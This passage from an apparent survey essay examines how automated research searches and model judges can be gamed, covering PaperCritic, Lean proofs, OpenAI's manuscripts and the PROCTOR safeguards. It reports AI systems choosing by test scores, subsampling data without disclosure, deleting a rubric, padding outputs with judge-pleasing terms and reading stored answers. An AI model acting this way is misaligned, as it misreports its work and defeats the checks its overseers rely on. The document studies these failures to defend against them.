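Researchers collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, 62% of them from human reviewers and the rest from a model. A criticism counted as good if its premises were correct and it raised a moderate or serious doubt about a main claim or its central evidence. Only 27% of the criticisms qualified, and 45% rested on a premise that was wrong or uncertain. Training a model to imitate past reviews would therefore have taught it to make many flawed criticisms.

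The reward combined precision, the share of the model's criticisms that are good, and recall, the share of the known good criticisms that it finds. Both are necessary, because a reviewer could get perfect precision by making one safe objection, or high recall by objecting to everything. As expected, precision fell from 47% to 13% when Ryu and colleagues left out the check for correct premises, and the model found only 10% of the known problems when they left out recall.

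With the full reward, 47% of PaperCritic's criticisms were good (its precision), and it found 51% of the known problems (its recall). Claude Opus 5, a far larger model, had a precision of 29% and a recall of 74%. On a combined measure, PaperCritic scored 45 and Opus scored 39, and PaperCritic still scored higher when a model from a different company did the grading. The training also carried over to papers from *Nature* journals, which suggests that PaperCritic learned more than the habits of one conference.

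The result is encouraging, but models did most of the labelling and grading. On seven papers, the model that labelled the data agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Seven experts each compared two reviews of a paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's to one by DeepSeek's model, but that sample is too small to settle much. More than half of PaperCritic's criticisms still failed the test.

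Ryu and colleagues tested PaperCritic on papers that had not been written to avoid its criticisms. They present it as an assistant for human reviewers, and using it as a fitness function would mean turning its list of criticisms into a number. If fewer criticisms meant higher fitness, a search could improve a paper's score by fixing faults, but also by making claims vaguer or leaving out details that a critic would need. A paper that claimed almost nothing could then score well, so a designer would have to reward substance separately, which would require the harder judgments that PaperCritic avoids.

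### Signals that a machine can detect

*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) raises a more basic objection, which applies even to a reviewer that detects its signals perfectly. The paper distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance whether its citations exist and its code reproduces its numbers. Epistemic filtering uses detectable signals to decide which work is more valuable. Hullman supports the first but argues that many developers move from it to the second without justifying the step.

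Replication is imperfect evidence that a result is true. If a method's lead comes from test data that leaked into training, the lead can reappear whenever someone repeats the comparison. A real improvement can fail to replicate because the test was too small or the original claim too broad. Preregistration has similar limits, as Yang and Shi found with their faulty score for surprise. If reviewers require it everywhere, they also penalize exploratory work that nobody could have planned in advance.

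The signals can also conflict, and their value can change over time. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the older Earth-centered one but at first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have rejected it.

Hullman agrees with Baumann and colleagues that model reviewers can be gamed, but thinks it is a mistake to wait for one that can't be. Any signal that decides which papers get attention will become a target, and authors will put less effort into whatever it leaves out. Hullman proposes that developers state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect, when it fails and how authors might adapt to it. This is sensible advice for a conference, where people can debate and revise the policy. An evolutionary search adapts within hours, so its designers would need to predict the adaptation or check for it while the search runs.

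*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, offers some support for the distinction. Before reading any machine-written paper, scientists set conditions that a good answer would have to meet. A model judge that used these conditions agreed with experts on all 41 decisions about whether a paper had followed the direction the experts asked for. Agreement fell to about 69% on scientific quality and impact. The judge did well where experts had already stated their aim in specific terms, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues with written criteria. The full agreement on those 41 decisions may not hold after a search has optimized against the same conditions.

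### The natural selection of bad science

Human science may already have gone through a slower form of selection for publishability. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a population of laboratories that put different amounts of effort into rigor. Less careful laboratories finish more studies and get more false positives, so they publish more. New laboratories copy the methods of those that published most. Over time, rigor declines and false findings increase, although no laboratory cheats or tries to lower standards.

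Scientific publishing resembles a judged search in the ways that matter most for the argument. Publications stand in for merit, and new laboratories adopt the methods of successful ones, so methods that produce more publications spread. In the same way, a language model's papers can become less reliable without any intention to deceive if the model varies what it writes and the judge keeps rewarding the wrong variations.

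The comparison holds less well for the cause of the decline. In the simulation, careless work wins because it is faster, but a search might give every candidate the same time and computation. Poor work then wins only if the judge can't tell it from good work, or if good work takes many more attempts to find. Real laboratories also face critics, rivals and the embarrassment of failed replications over many years, and their members may care about being right, while a candidate in an archive faces only the evaluator. But a research team, unlike a scientific field, can rescore its entire archive with a better evaluator in an afternoon and restart the search from an earlier point.

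## Research tasks that can be checked only in part

A team can rescore its archive only if it has a better evaluator than the one that misled it. For a cap set, a few more lines of code may be enough. For most research, code can settle some of the claims but not others, so it doesn't help much to call a task simply "verifiable" or "unverifiable". Three questions describe a task better:

1. Which claims does the check cover?
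2. How well does passing the check stand for the goal?
3. What can selection still exploit?

| Task | What the check covers | How well it stands for the goal | What selection can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial construction | Validity and size of the object | Fully, if the goal is a larger object | Very little, if the arithmetic is exact |
| Formal proof | Every step from the assumptions to the formal statement | Well, if the statement has the intended meaning | Statements that are easier than the intended one |
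| Systems heuristic | Speed or cost on the test workloads | Well, if real workloads are similar | Missing requirements and quirks of the workloads |
| Machine-learning benchmark | Score on a fixed set of questions | Moderately, since users care about other questions | Lucky scores and leaked answers |
| Simulation | Outcome in the simulated system | As well as the simulator matches reality | Whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
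| Laboratory hypothesis | Result of an experiment under particular conditions | Partly, since a cell line is not a patient | Noise and effects that imitate the desired one |
| Complete paper | Whether the code runs and the citations exist | Poorly, since a worthless paper can pass | Overstated claims and selective reporting |

The answers depend on the goal as well as the code. Checking the size of a cap set is enough if a mathematician wants a larger one, but it tests almost nothing if the aim is a new idea in combinatorics. A designer can make nearly any task look verifiable by narrowing the goal to what code can compute. An exact score doesn't guarantee a good answer to the second question either, since the scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions was scored exactly.

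### Formal proofs and their statements

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules, so a search for formal proofs can't succeed with a persuasive but faulty argument. But it can still prove the wrong theorem if the formal statement is mistaken. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 0 − 1 equals 0. If someone forgets to specify integers when stating that subtracting 1 always makes a number smaller, the statement is false, and a model can correctly refute it. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a theorem mistakenly assumes that a function is both zero and positive at the same point, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

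A mistake in a formal statement does more harm to a search when the model writes the statement. If a mathematician writes it and the model can change only the proof, the mistake affects one theorem and somebody may notice. If the model writes both and its fitness is the number of theorems Lean accepts, selection will favor statements that are easy to prove, including faulty ones.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" of this that wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors,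 (x − 1)²(x + 1).

This happens because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the formal statement. The model can therefore succeed by repairing an error in the written proof or by replacing the whole argument. If the written proof is wrong, the model has to do one or the other.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. The company published both versions. One estimate in the written proof requires four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. For an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the two versions differ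 in both the bound and the argument.

None of this means the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about that. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who used the four-derivative estimate in other work would be relying on a step that this Lean theorem doesn't confirm.

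Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. No computer can solve that problem in every case. Experts can still compare a single theorem with its formal version, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

A correct proof may also teach mathematicians very little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof but have struggled to gain any understanding from its 166 pages. Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". A search that rewarded only acceptance by Lean would give the rewritten proof no higher score.

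### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI therefore made at least one round of selection, much of it without a mechanical check. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, a figure Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave in late November.

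OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mistakes can spread the same way in an evolutionary search's archive when later candidates build on a faulty parent. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs. Lean is good at catching sign errors, so formalizing the remaining results would probably expose more of them.

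Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Their number matters because even a strict review loses precision when most answers are wrong. If 300 of 4,000 answers were right, and a review accepted all of those and just 2% of the rest, about one in five accepted answers would be wrong.

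These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's review may be much better or worse than that. OpenAI has made at least one such mistake before, on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. It published its attempts in February 2026 and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. One submission it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

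Even if all 722 manuscripts had Lean versions, people would still have a good deal to judge. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean certificate for every result, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect a missing citation, so a search that used it alone would not distinguish borrowed ideas from new ones.

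### The best of a hundred test scores

Code can compute a benchmark score in machine learning as exactly as the size of a cap set, by counting how many of a program's answers are correct. But researchers usually want to know how the program will do on questions that aren't in the test, and the score only estimates that.

Suppose 100 versions of a program all have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would answer 80% of an unlimited supply of similar questions correctly. On a test with 1,000 questions, their scores would vary by chance around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will score about 83.2% on average. This score overstates the winner's accuracy because of the optimizer's curse, even though the evaluator counted the correct answers exactly. On 1,000 new questions, the winner would average 80%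 again.

Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 versions has a true accuracy of 82%, it will get the top score only about one time in five. With a larger test of 10,000 questions, the winner's score would be only about one point too high. This bias is also smaller when versions tend to fail on the same questions, as close relatives in an evolutionary search probably do.

Researchers usually remedy this by dividing the data into three parts. They fit each program on the training set, choose among programs with the validation set, and run the winner once on the test set. The winner's validation score will be too high, but its test score won't be, as long as nobody uses the test score to choose again.

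### Two AI scientist systems that used the test set

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined whether systems that automate research maintain this division. They studied Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, which both run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't rely on memory. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for classifying sequences of colored shapes.

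Each system runs several experiments and scores them internally to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects, each with five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. If the systems had ignored the test data, their choices would have stayed about the same.

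| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test results, and the AI Scientist relied on them more. But the reversed scores are an artificial case. A careful researcher would also worry about an experiment that does very well in validation and badly on the test, and could reasonably pass it over. The mistake is to choose an experiment by its test score and then report that score as if it were an independent check. Reversing the scores also doesn't measure how much this practice inflates the results in the systems' papers.

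In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could be expected to score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In these runs it had taken a smaller sample of the dataset it was given or generated its own data, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose such changes. It hadn't trained on the test data, which the experiment was designed to detect. Luo and colleagues suspect that the system's internal feedback favors quick solutions that score well. As in AlphaEvolve's triangle problem, the fault was easy to notice because the researchers knew which scores were impossible.

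The AI Scientist also chose easier benchmarks when it could tell which ones were easy. It took 18% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five groups when it had no information about earlier results, and 47% when the prompt included the best known score on each benchmark. Even if each score is exact, this selection gives a misleading picture of the method.

Someone who reads only the finished paper has little chance of finding such faults. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them in a collection where half of the projects were faulty. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the code and logs. Even with the code and logs, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the faults, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones. Still, a judge that reads only the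 manuscript, such as the Automated Reviewer, probably misses many of these faults.

### Running every idea

If descriptions of ideas are a poor guide to their merit, a search can test the ideas by running them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for machine learning. A model proposes an idea in words, and a second model call turns it into changes to an existing program. The system runs the changed program on graphics processors and uses the result as the idea's fitness. Later prompts contain earlier ideas and their results, with instructions either to combine the successful ideas or to propose something different.

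The system was tested on two problems. The first was to train a small language model faster, and the second was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Each search lasted ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for the first problem and 50 for the second.

| Problem | Starting program | Best found by search | Best human result |
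|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a target error in language modeling | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

On the language-modeling problem, the evolutionary search also did better than sampling the same number of ideas independently, up to 240 ideas. This comparison used only GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over more rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

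The 21-point gain in mathematics is too large to be luck, but the 0.6-point lead over the best human result, by a student in a Stanford course, could easily be. Each idea's score was its highest validation accuracy at any point during training, and the winner was the best of about 500 ideas on the same validation data. The student's entry probably benefited from some selection too, so it is hard to say which was better. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the winning ideas work on other datasets or with larger models. Their results therefore show that the search improved these two programs under these conditions, but do not establish that it found better training methods.

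Even to support this narrower claim, the team had to guard against exploits. A language model's error measures how well it predicts each next piece of text, but during development, several changes to the model let it use the text it was supposed to predict. The team therefore made the final evaluation reveal the text one piece at a time. For the mathematics problem, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the system couldn't change.

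The score also depends on whether a model can turn the idea into working code. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. An idea that fails this way may be excellent, but the search cannot detect that.

This bias had a larger effect when Si and colleagues used the results as rewards for reinforcement learning, where ideas that failed to run received no reward. The average accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 25% to 34%, but the best ideas didn't improve. On the language-modeling problem, 119 of the 128 ideas in a late round were versions of the same two simple changes, compared with 51 at the start. The researchers think the model learned to avoid complex ideas because they failed more often. Although the reward for each experiment was accurate, the search was still poor at finding discoveries,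 which depend more on the best ideas than on the average.

The score did not measure novelty. Several ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months. This could mean that the models can work near the frontier of the field, but a search that rewards only performance does not penalize repeating existing work. Si and colleagues suggest that future systems could also reward ideas for being novel and interesting. That would bring back the problems of a model judge unless someone finds a reliable way to compute these qualities.

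### Equations and simulations

In the natural sciences, a formula can fit the data without being the law that produced them. The force that pulls a pendulum back is proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle in radians. For small angles, θ − θ³/6 is almost the same. At 0.5 radians the two formulas give 0.4794 and 0.4792, which are too close for an ordinary experiment to distinguish. At 3 radians they give 0.14 and −1.5. A search that scored formulas only on small swings could pick either one.

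*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on 12 problems of this kind, where the benchmark's designers knew the true equation. Each island in the search has an agent that can run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. On these problems the agent had the training data, so it could compute the score itself and study where a formula failed. The system recovered the structure of more true equations than a version without experiments or several established methods did. Recovering the structure is better evidence than a close fit, because the search's score measured only how well a formula matched the data. A scientist with a new dataset has no true equation to compare with, but can test a formula on conditions that the data didn't cover, such as wider swings.

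The same system evolved rules for a simulated factory with ten machines. Jobs arrive at random, and each consists of 2 to 14 operations on different machines. Whenever a machine becomes free, the rule determines which waiting operation goes next. The evaluator excludes the first 500 jobs and compares the average lateness of the next 2,000 with that under a published rule. It runs ten random streams of jobs in each of five scenarios, which differ in how busy the factory is and how tight the deadlines are.

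The agents couldn't see these streams and had to generate their own for practice. Peng and colleagues also withheld anything candidate programs printed during scoring, so that they couldn't leak the hidden data to the agent. They then tested the final rules on ten new streams per scenario. With all three language models they tried, the average result was better than with OpenEvolve or the version without experiments.

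The rules therefore kept their advantage on data that the search had not used, a test that Si and colleagues did not run on their ideas. But the new streams came from the same five scenarios, so they can't show how the rules would perform with different deadlines or a different level of demand. A real factory also has breakdowns and urgent orders, which may favor another rule. If the simulator omits something important, thousands of new streams will omit it too, and only data from a real factory could reveal the problem.

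### When each check is an experiment

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) distinguishes four ways in which systems carry out a research plan: by running code, using scientific software, controlling laboratory robots or leaving steps to people. Systems for machine-learning research most often run code, probably in part because such experiments can be repeated quickly enough. A search with 500 candidates is feasible when each experiment takes half an hour on a graphics processor, but it would take nearly ten years in a laboratory that could test one candidate a week.

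A laboratory result also usually establishes less than its sponsor wants to know. If a compound kills leukemia cells in a dish, the result supports a claim about those cells at that dose. A search that rewarded only the number of dead cancer cells would favor general poisons, so the experiment needs healthy cells for comparison. Even then, it would not show whether the compound reaches the cancer in a patient's body and does the patient more good than harm.

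Because a laboratory can test so few candidates, a search has fewer chances to find an exploit in the experiment itself. But the shortage may also lead designers to use a simulation or a model's prediction to choose which candidates to test, and the search can query that substitute thousands of times before anyone runs an experiment. The candidates that reach the laboratory may then be the ones that best exploit the substitute's errors. Testing a few randomly chosen candidates as well would help reveal this, but it would leave fewer experiments for the most promising ones.

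## Combining mechanical checks with a model's judgment

When a model chooses which compounds a laboratory tests, the results will reveal many of its mistakes, but nothing later in a search can reveal them if the same model's rating decides which hypotheses the search keeps. The harm a model judge does therefore depends on whether later steps can reveal its mistakes, as well as on how accurate it is.

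### Four roles for a judge

A gate is a mechanical check that a candidate must pass however a model judges it. Designers can put a model judge before a gate, after it, or in its place.

| Role of the judge | What an error costs | Whether a later check can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing directions | Time spent on a poor direction, or a good one that nobody tries | Yes for poor directions, no for missed ones |
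| Ordering candidates for costly tests | Wasted tests, or a good candidate that never gets one | Yes for overrated candidates, no for underrated ones |
| Choosing among candidates that passed a gate | A worse winner, though one that has the property the gate checks | Only if somebody tests what the judge was choosing by |
| Deciding alone | A false or worthless winner, whose faults later candidates inherit | Not within the search |

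Even a poor judge can help in deciding which candidates to test first. Suppose a laboratory can test ten of 1,000 candidates, and only ten of the 1,000 are sound. Testing ten at random would find 0.1 sound candidates on average. A judge that accepts all the sound candidates and 5% of the others would cut the list to about 60, and testing ten at random from that list would find about 1.7. On average, more than eight of the ten would still fail, but the laboratory tests would show which ones were unsound.

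*Scaling Science* (2026) points out that underrating is harder to notice than overrating, because a valuable candidate that a judge rates too low may never be tested. The judge's biases can then grow over time, since they influence what the search explores next. One of the baselines in *Janus* (2026) limits the damage from overrating. A language model predicts a new program's quality from its code and the real results of earlier programs. Only programs that the real evaluator has found valid can join the population, and every real result becomes available for later predictions.

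A test that needs little compute can sometimes replace the model judge. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives each candidate a short training run of 50,000 steps. Better candidates get 200,000 steps, and a small pool gets a million, which takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours per candidate. A short run may underrate an algorithm that learns slowly at first, but persuasive wording can't raise the algorithm's score, as it might with a model judge.

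If a mechanical check admits only valid proofs, a model judge choosing among them can at worst pick an ugly or unimportant one. A check that only confirms that a program runs offers very little protection against the judge picking an incorrect program.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) argues for letting the judge decide alone. Its system breaks a vague goal into specific requirements, which are meant to keep the judge's decisions consistent and the selection effective. This is plausible, since judges have done better elsewhere when experts wrote the criteria in advance, but a judge can also make the same error consistently.

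### The optimizer that deleted the rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong during several months of automatic prompt optimization. In one case, a model judge rated software projects from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and code compared its ratings with reference scores. A second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept the version with the smallest average error. The original instructions had an average error of 0.96 points.

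The optimizer then replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric, the judge replied in free text that contained none of the expected ratings. The parser, the code that extracts the ratings, filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell to 0.92, and the system promoted the prompt without a rubric as its best version.

Giving every project a 3 can produce a lower average error than a real judge's scores because 3 is near the middle of the scale. If the reference scores for three projects are 2, 3 and 4 and a generous judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.33. Giving all three a 3 reduces the average error to 0.67, but it doesn't distinguish the best project from the worst.

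This incident belongs with the faulty code evaluators and wasn't the judge's fault. The code correctly computed an error, but from ratings that the judge had never given. A few lines that count a missing rating as a failure would fix it. *RLDISCOVER* takes a similar precaution. Before reporting a winner, it reloads the program, checks that the required functions are there, and compares it with the starting program to detect silent fallbacks.

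Another of Wahi's optimizers did exploit a judge. This judge compared a system's explanations of contract problems with those of human reviewers and favored certain terms. The optimizer told the system to begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding the problems.

### Separating proposal, approval and action

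Wahi's later system, called PROCTOR, divides these powers among several components. An optimizer drafts a change to a prompt but can't apply it. Code then rejects the draft if it

- adds more than one example or, in most cases, makes more than two edits,
- tells the system to read files or run commands, or
- breaks the prompt or changes its required output format.

If the draft passes, a second model, which Wahi calls the Teacher, judges whether it states a general rule or only memorizes a case. The Teacher can reject a draft but can't write or apply one. A coordinating agent applies the approved change, reruns the training cases, and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

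A draft needs approval from both the code and the Teacher, so a mistake by the Teacher can't let through a draft that the code rejects. If each draft instead earned 1 point for passing the code's checks and up to 10 for the Teacher's opinion, a persuasive draft could fail the checks and still outscore one that passed.

Separating proposal from approval and action also makes it harder for one model to exploit the whole system. In early runs without this separation, agents that could read files found the answers in saved results and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. After Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, they scored 68.1%. PROCTOR's optimizer has no access to files.

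The system also holds out some cases before it starts. The models that propose and review changes never see them, and the coordinating agent sees only the overall pass rate. In the largest test suite, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalization. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

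PROCTOR also uses canaries, which are test cases that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score suggests that the system has found the answers. The idea came from a faulty test case that required the system to flag an ordinary period as a serious violation. Canaries can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated, but they probably wouldn't reveal the preamble, because a system that only uses wording the judge prefers would still fail them.

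### What the safeguards missed

Over about 50 rounds, the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. The Teacher had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Not every rejection prevented harm. Two drafts were rejected for adding too many examples because the optimizer's instructions allowed three while the code allowed only one. The 13 also include the deletion of the rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

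The judges' faults were harder to fix. One program never released the memory it used, so it would eventually crash. The judge praised the program's style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Four rounds of changes to the rubric did not raise exact agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five projects out of 54.

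The optimizer can exploit the Teacher too. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the optimizer gets up to three attempts and keeps the earlier objections in its context. A draft that passes on the third attempt may therefore suit the Teacher better without being a better draft.

When answers are free-form, rerunning the cases isn't a mechanical check either, because a model decides whether each answer passes and code only counts the passes. Wording that exploits this model would raise the pass rate on both the training and held-out cases, so PROCTOR would keep it.

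The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't reliably show how often. It comes from one practitioner, who used models from a single family. Nine of the ten test suites concern legal and commercial documents, and most have fewer than 20 cases. A model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 software projects. Outsiders can't repeat the work, because the systems run on private infrastructure. Wahi also doesn't compare PROCTOR with the same system without safeguards, so we can't tell how much harm the safeguards prevented.

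### Overruling a vote only with evidence

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested a similar restriction on a judge's authority in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*. They used HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and compared ways of choosing one answer to each question from a set produced by small Qwen models. One was a majority vote, which picks the most common answer without a judge. Another was to give a judge, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, full authority to pick any answer in the set.

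Under the restricted rule, the judge's choice replaces the majority's answer only with a certificate, meaning that the judge's choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority's answer doesn't. For example, if the majority answers "1912" and the judge prefers "1921", the system uses 1921 if only that date is in the documents, but keeps 1912 if both are. If neither date is there, the system can use a newly derived answer, called a repair, as long as it appears in the documents.

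| Way of choosing | Correct out of 30 | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4 (13.3%) | 46 (15.3%) |
| Majority vote | 6 (20.0%) | 46 (15.3%) |
| Judge with full authority | 3 (10.0%) | 47 (15.7%) |
| Restricted rule | 8 (26.7%) | 52 (17.3%) |

The researchers fixed the rule before testing it on the 30 questions. It corrected two of the majority's mistakes and overturned none of its correct answers. But that lead could easily be luck, because if the two methods were equally good, the two questions on which they differ would both favor the same method half the time (p = 0.5). The lead of five over the judge with full authority is stronger evidence, but it also falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06).

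On the larger set, the judge with full authority did about as well as the majority vote. The finding that it did worse therefore rests on a difference of three questions in the small sample. The restricted rule kept a modest lead.

Some of that lead may not come from restricting the judge. On the 30 questions, the rule replaced the majority's answer eight times, four times with the judge's choice and four times with a repair. A repair is a new answer that the other methods could not choose. The rule also came first on 500 arithmetic problems, with 58.2% correct, compared with 56.8% for the judge and 55.8% for the majority. On those problems, however, the rule uses a recomputed answer whenever possible, regardless of the judge's preference.

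The certificate is also crude, because a name can appear in a document without answering the question, and a correct answer in different words gets no certificate. The idea could still be useful in research if the certificate were an experimental result or a formal proof, but it would be useless if the search could write the supporting documents itself.

### Why judges from different companies share mistakes

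A panel of judges helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all n judges count. When the judges always err together, ρ is 1 and the panel is worth a single judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could raise that to at most about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On this task and two similar ones, the best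 single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Some of the judges' errors may be defensible, since the correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed.

Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

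The weaker open models' errors were more independent than the leading models' errors, but also more frequent. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage.

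Neither study ran a search. Shared errors would probably do more damage in a search, because it can move towards candidates that every judge overrates. Zhou found this happening when training against a panel of judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before deciding how to combine the votes.

### Checks from outside the search

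Trusted answers are also useful for checking the results of a search guided by a model judge. Yang and Shi recommend reporting precision on a checkable subset alongside any judge's score. For example, if a search proposes 500 hypotheses and published tables can settle 60 of them, researchers can count how many of the 60 are true. When Yang and Shi optimized a harness for a judge's ratings, its precision fell as its ratings rose, which this check would have revealed.

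With 60 hypotheses and a precision of 80%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The team would notice a fall to 40%, but probably not a fall to 75%. The subset may also be unrepresentative, because claims that can be checked against a table are often simpler than the rest. If the results influence selection, the search may improve only the kinds of claims that are checked. Zhou avoided this by keeping the correct answers out of every prompt and using them only to audit the judge.

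Held-out data can show whether a search has merely fitted the cases it used. *EvoRank* (2026) evolves programs that rank items as a search engine does. It scores candidates on a small part of its data and uses a separate audit on a larger part to decide which results count. This protects against lucky scores, but the audit can't detect a missing requirement if the omission is in code it shares with the scoring.

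Replication has a similar limit. Repeating an experiment can expose a chance result, but it won't expose a faulty measure if the second experiment uses the same one. Three rounds of confirmation failed to expose the fault in Yang and Shi's score for surprise, and they now recommend checking the score before the first round. They could have found the fault without running the models again, by counting the true hypotheses of each kind that the score could reward.

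Experts can detect problems that nobody has written a check for, such as an old idea presented as new, but their time is scarce. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one case in which a pool of 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees for each proof. They assessed novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions. A search with thousands of candidates can't get this kind of review for each one, so a model judge usually selects the candidates that experts see.

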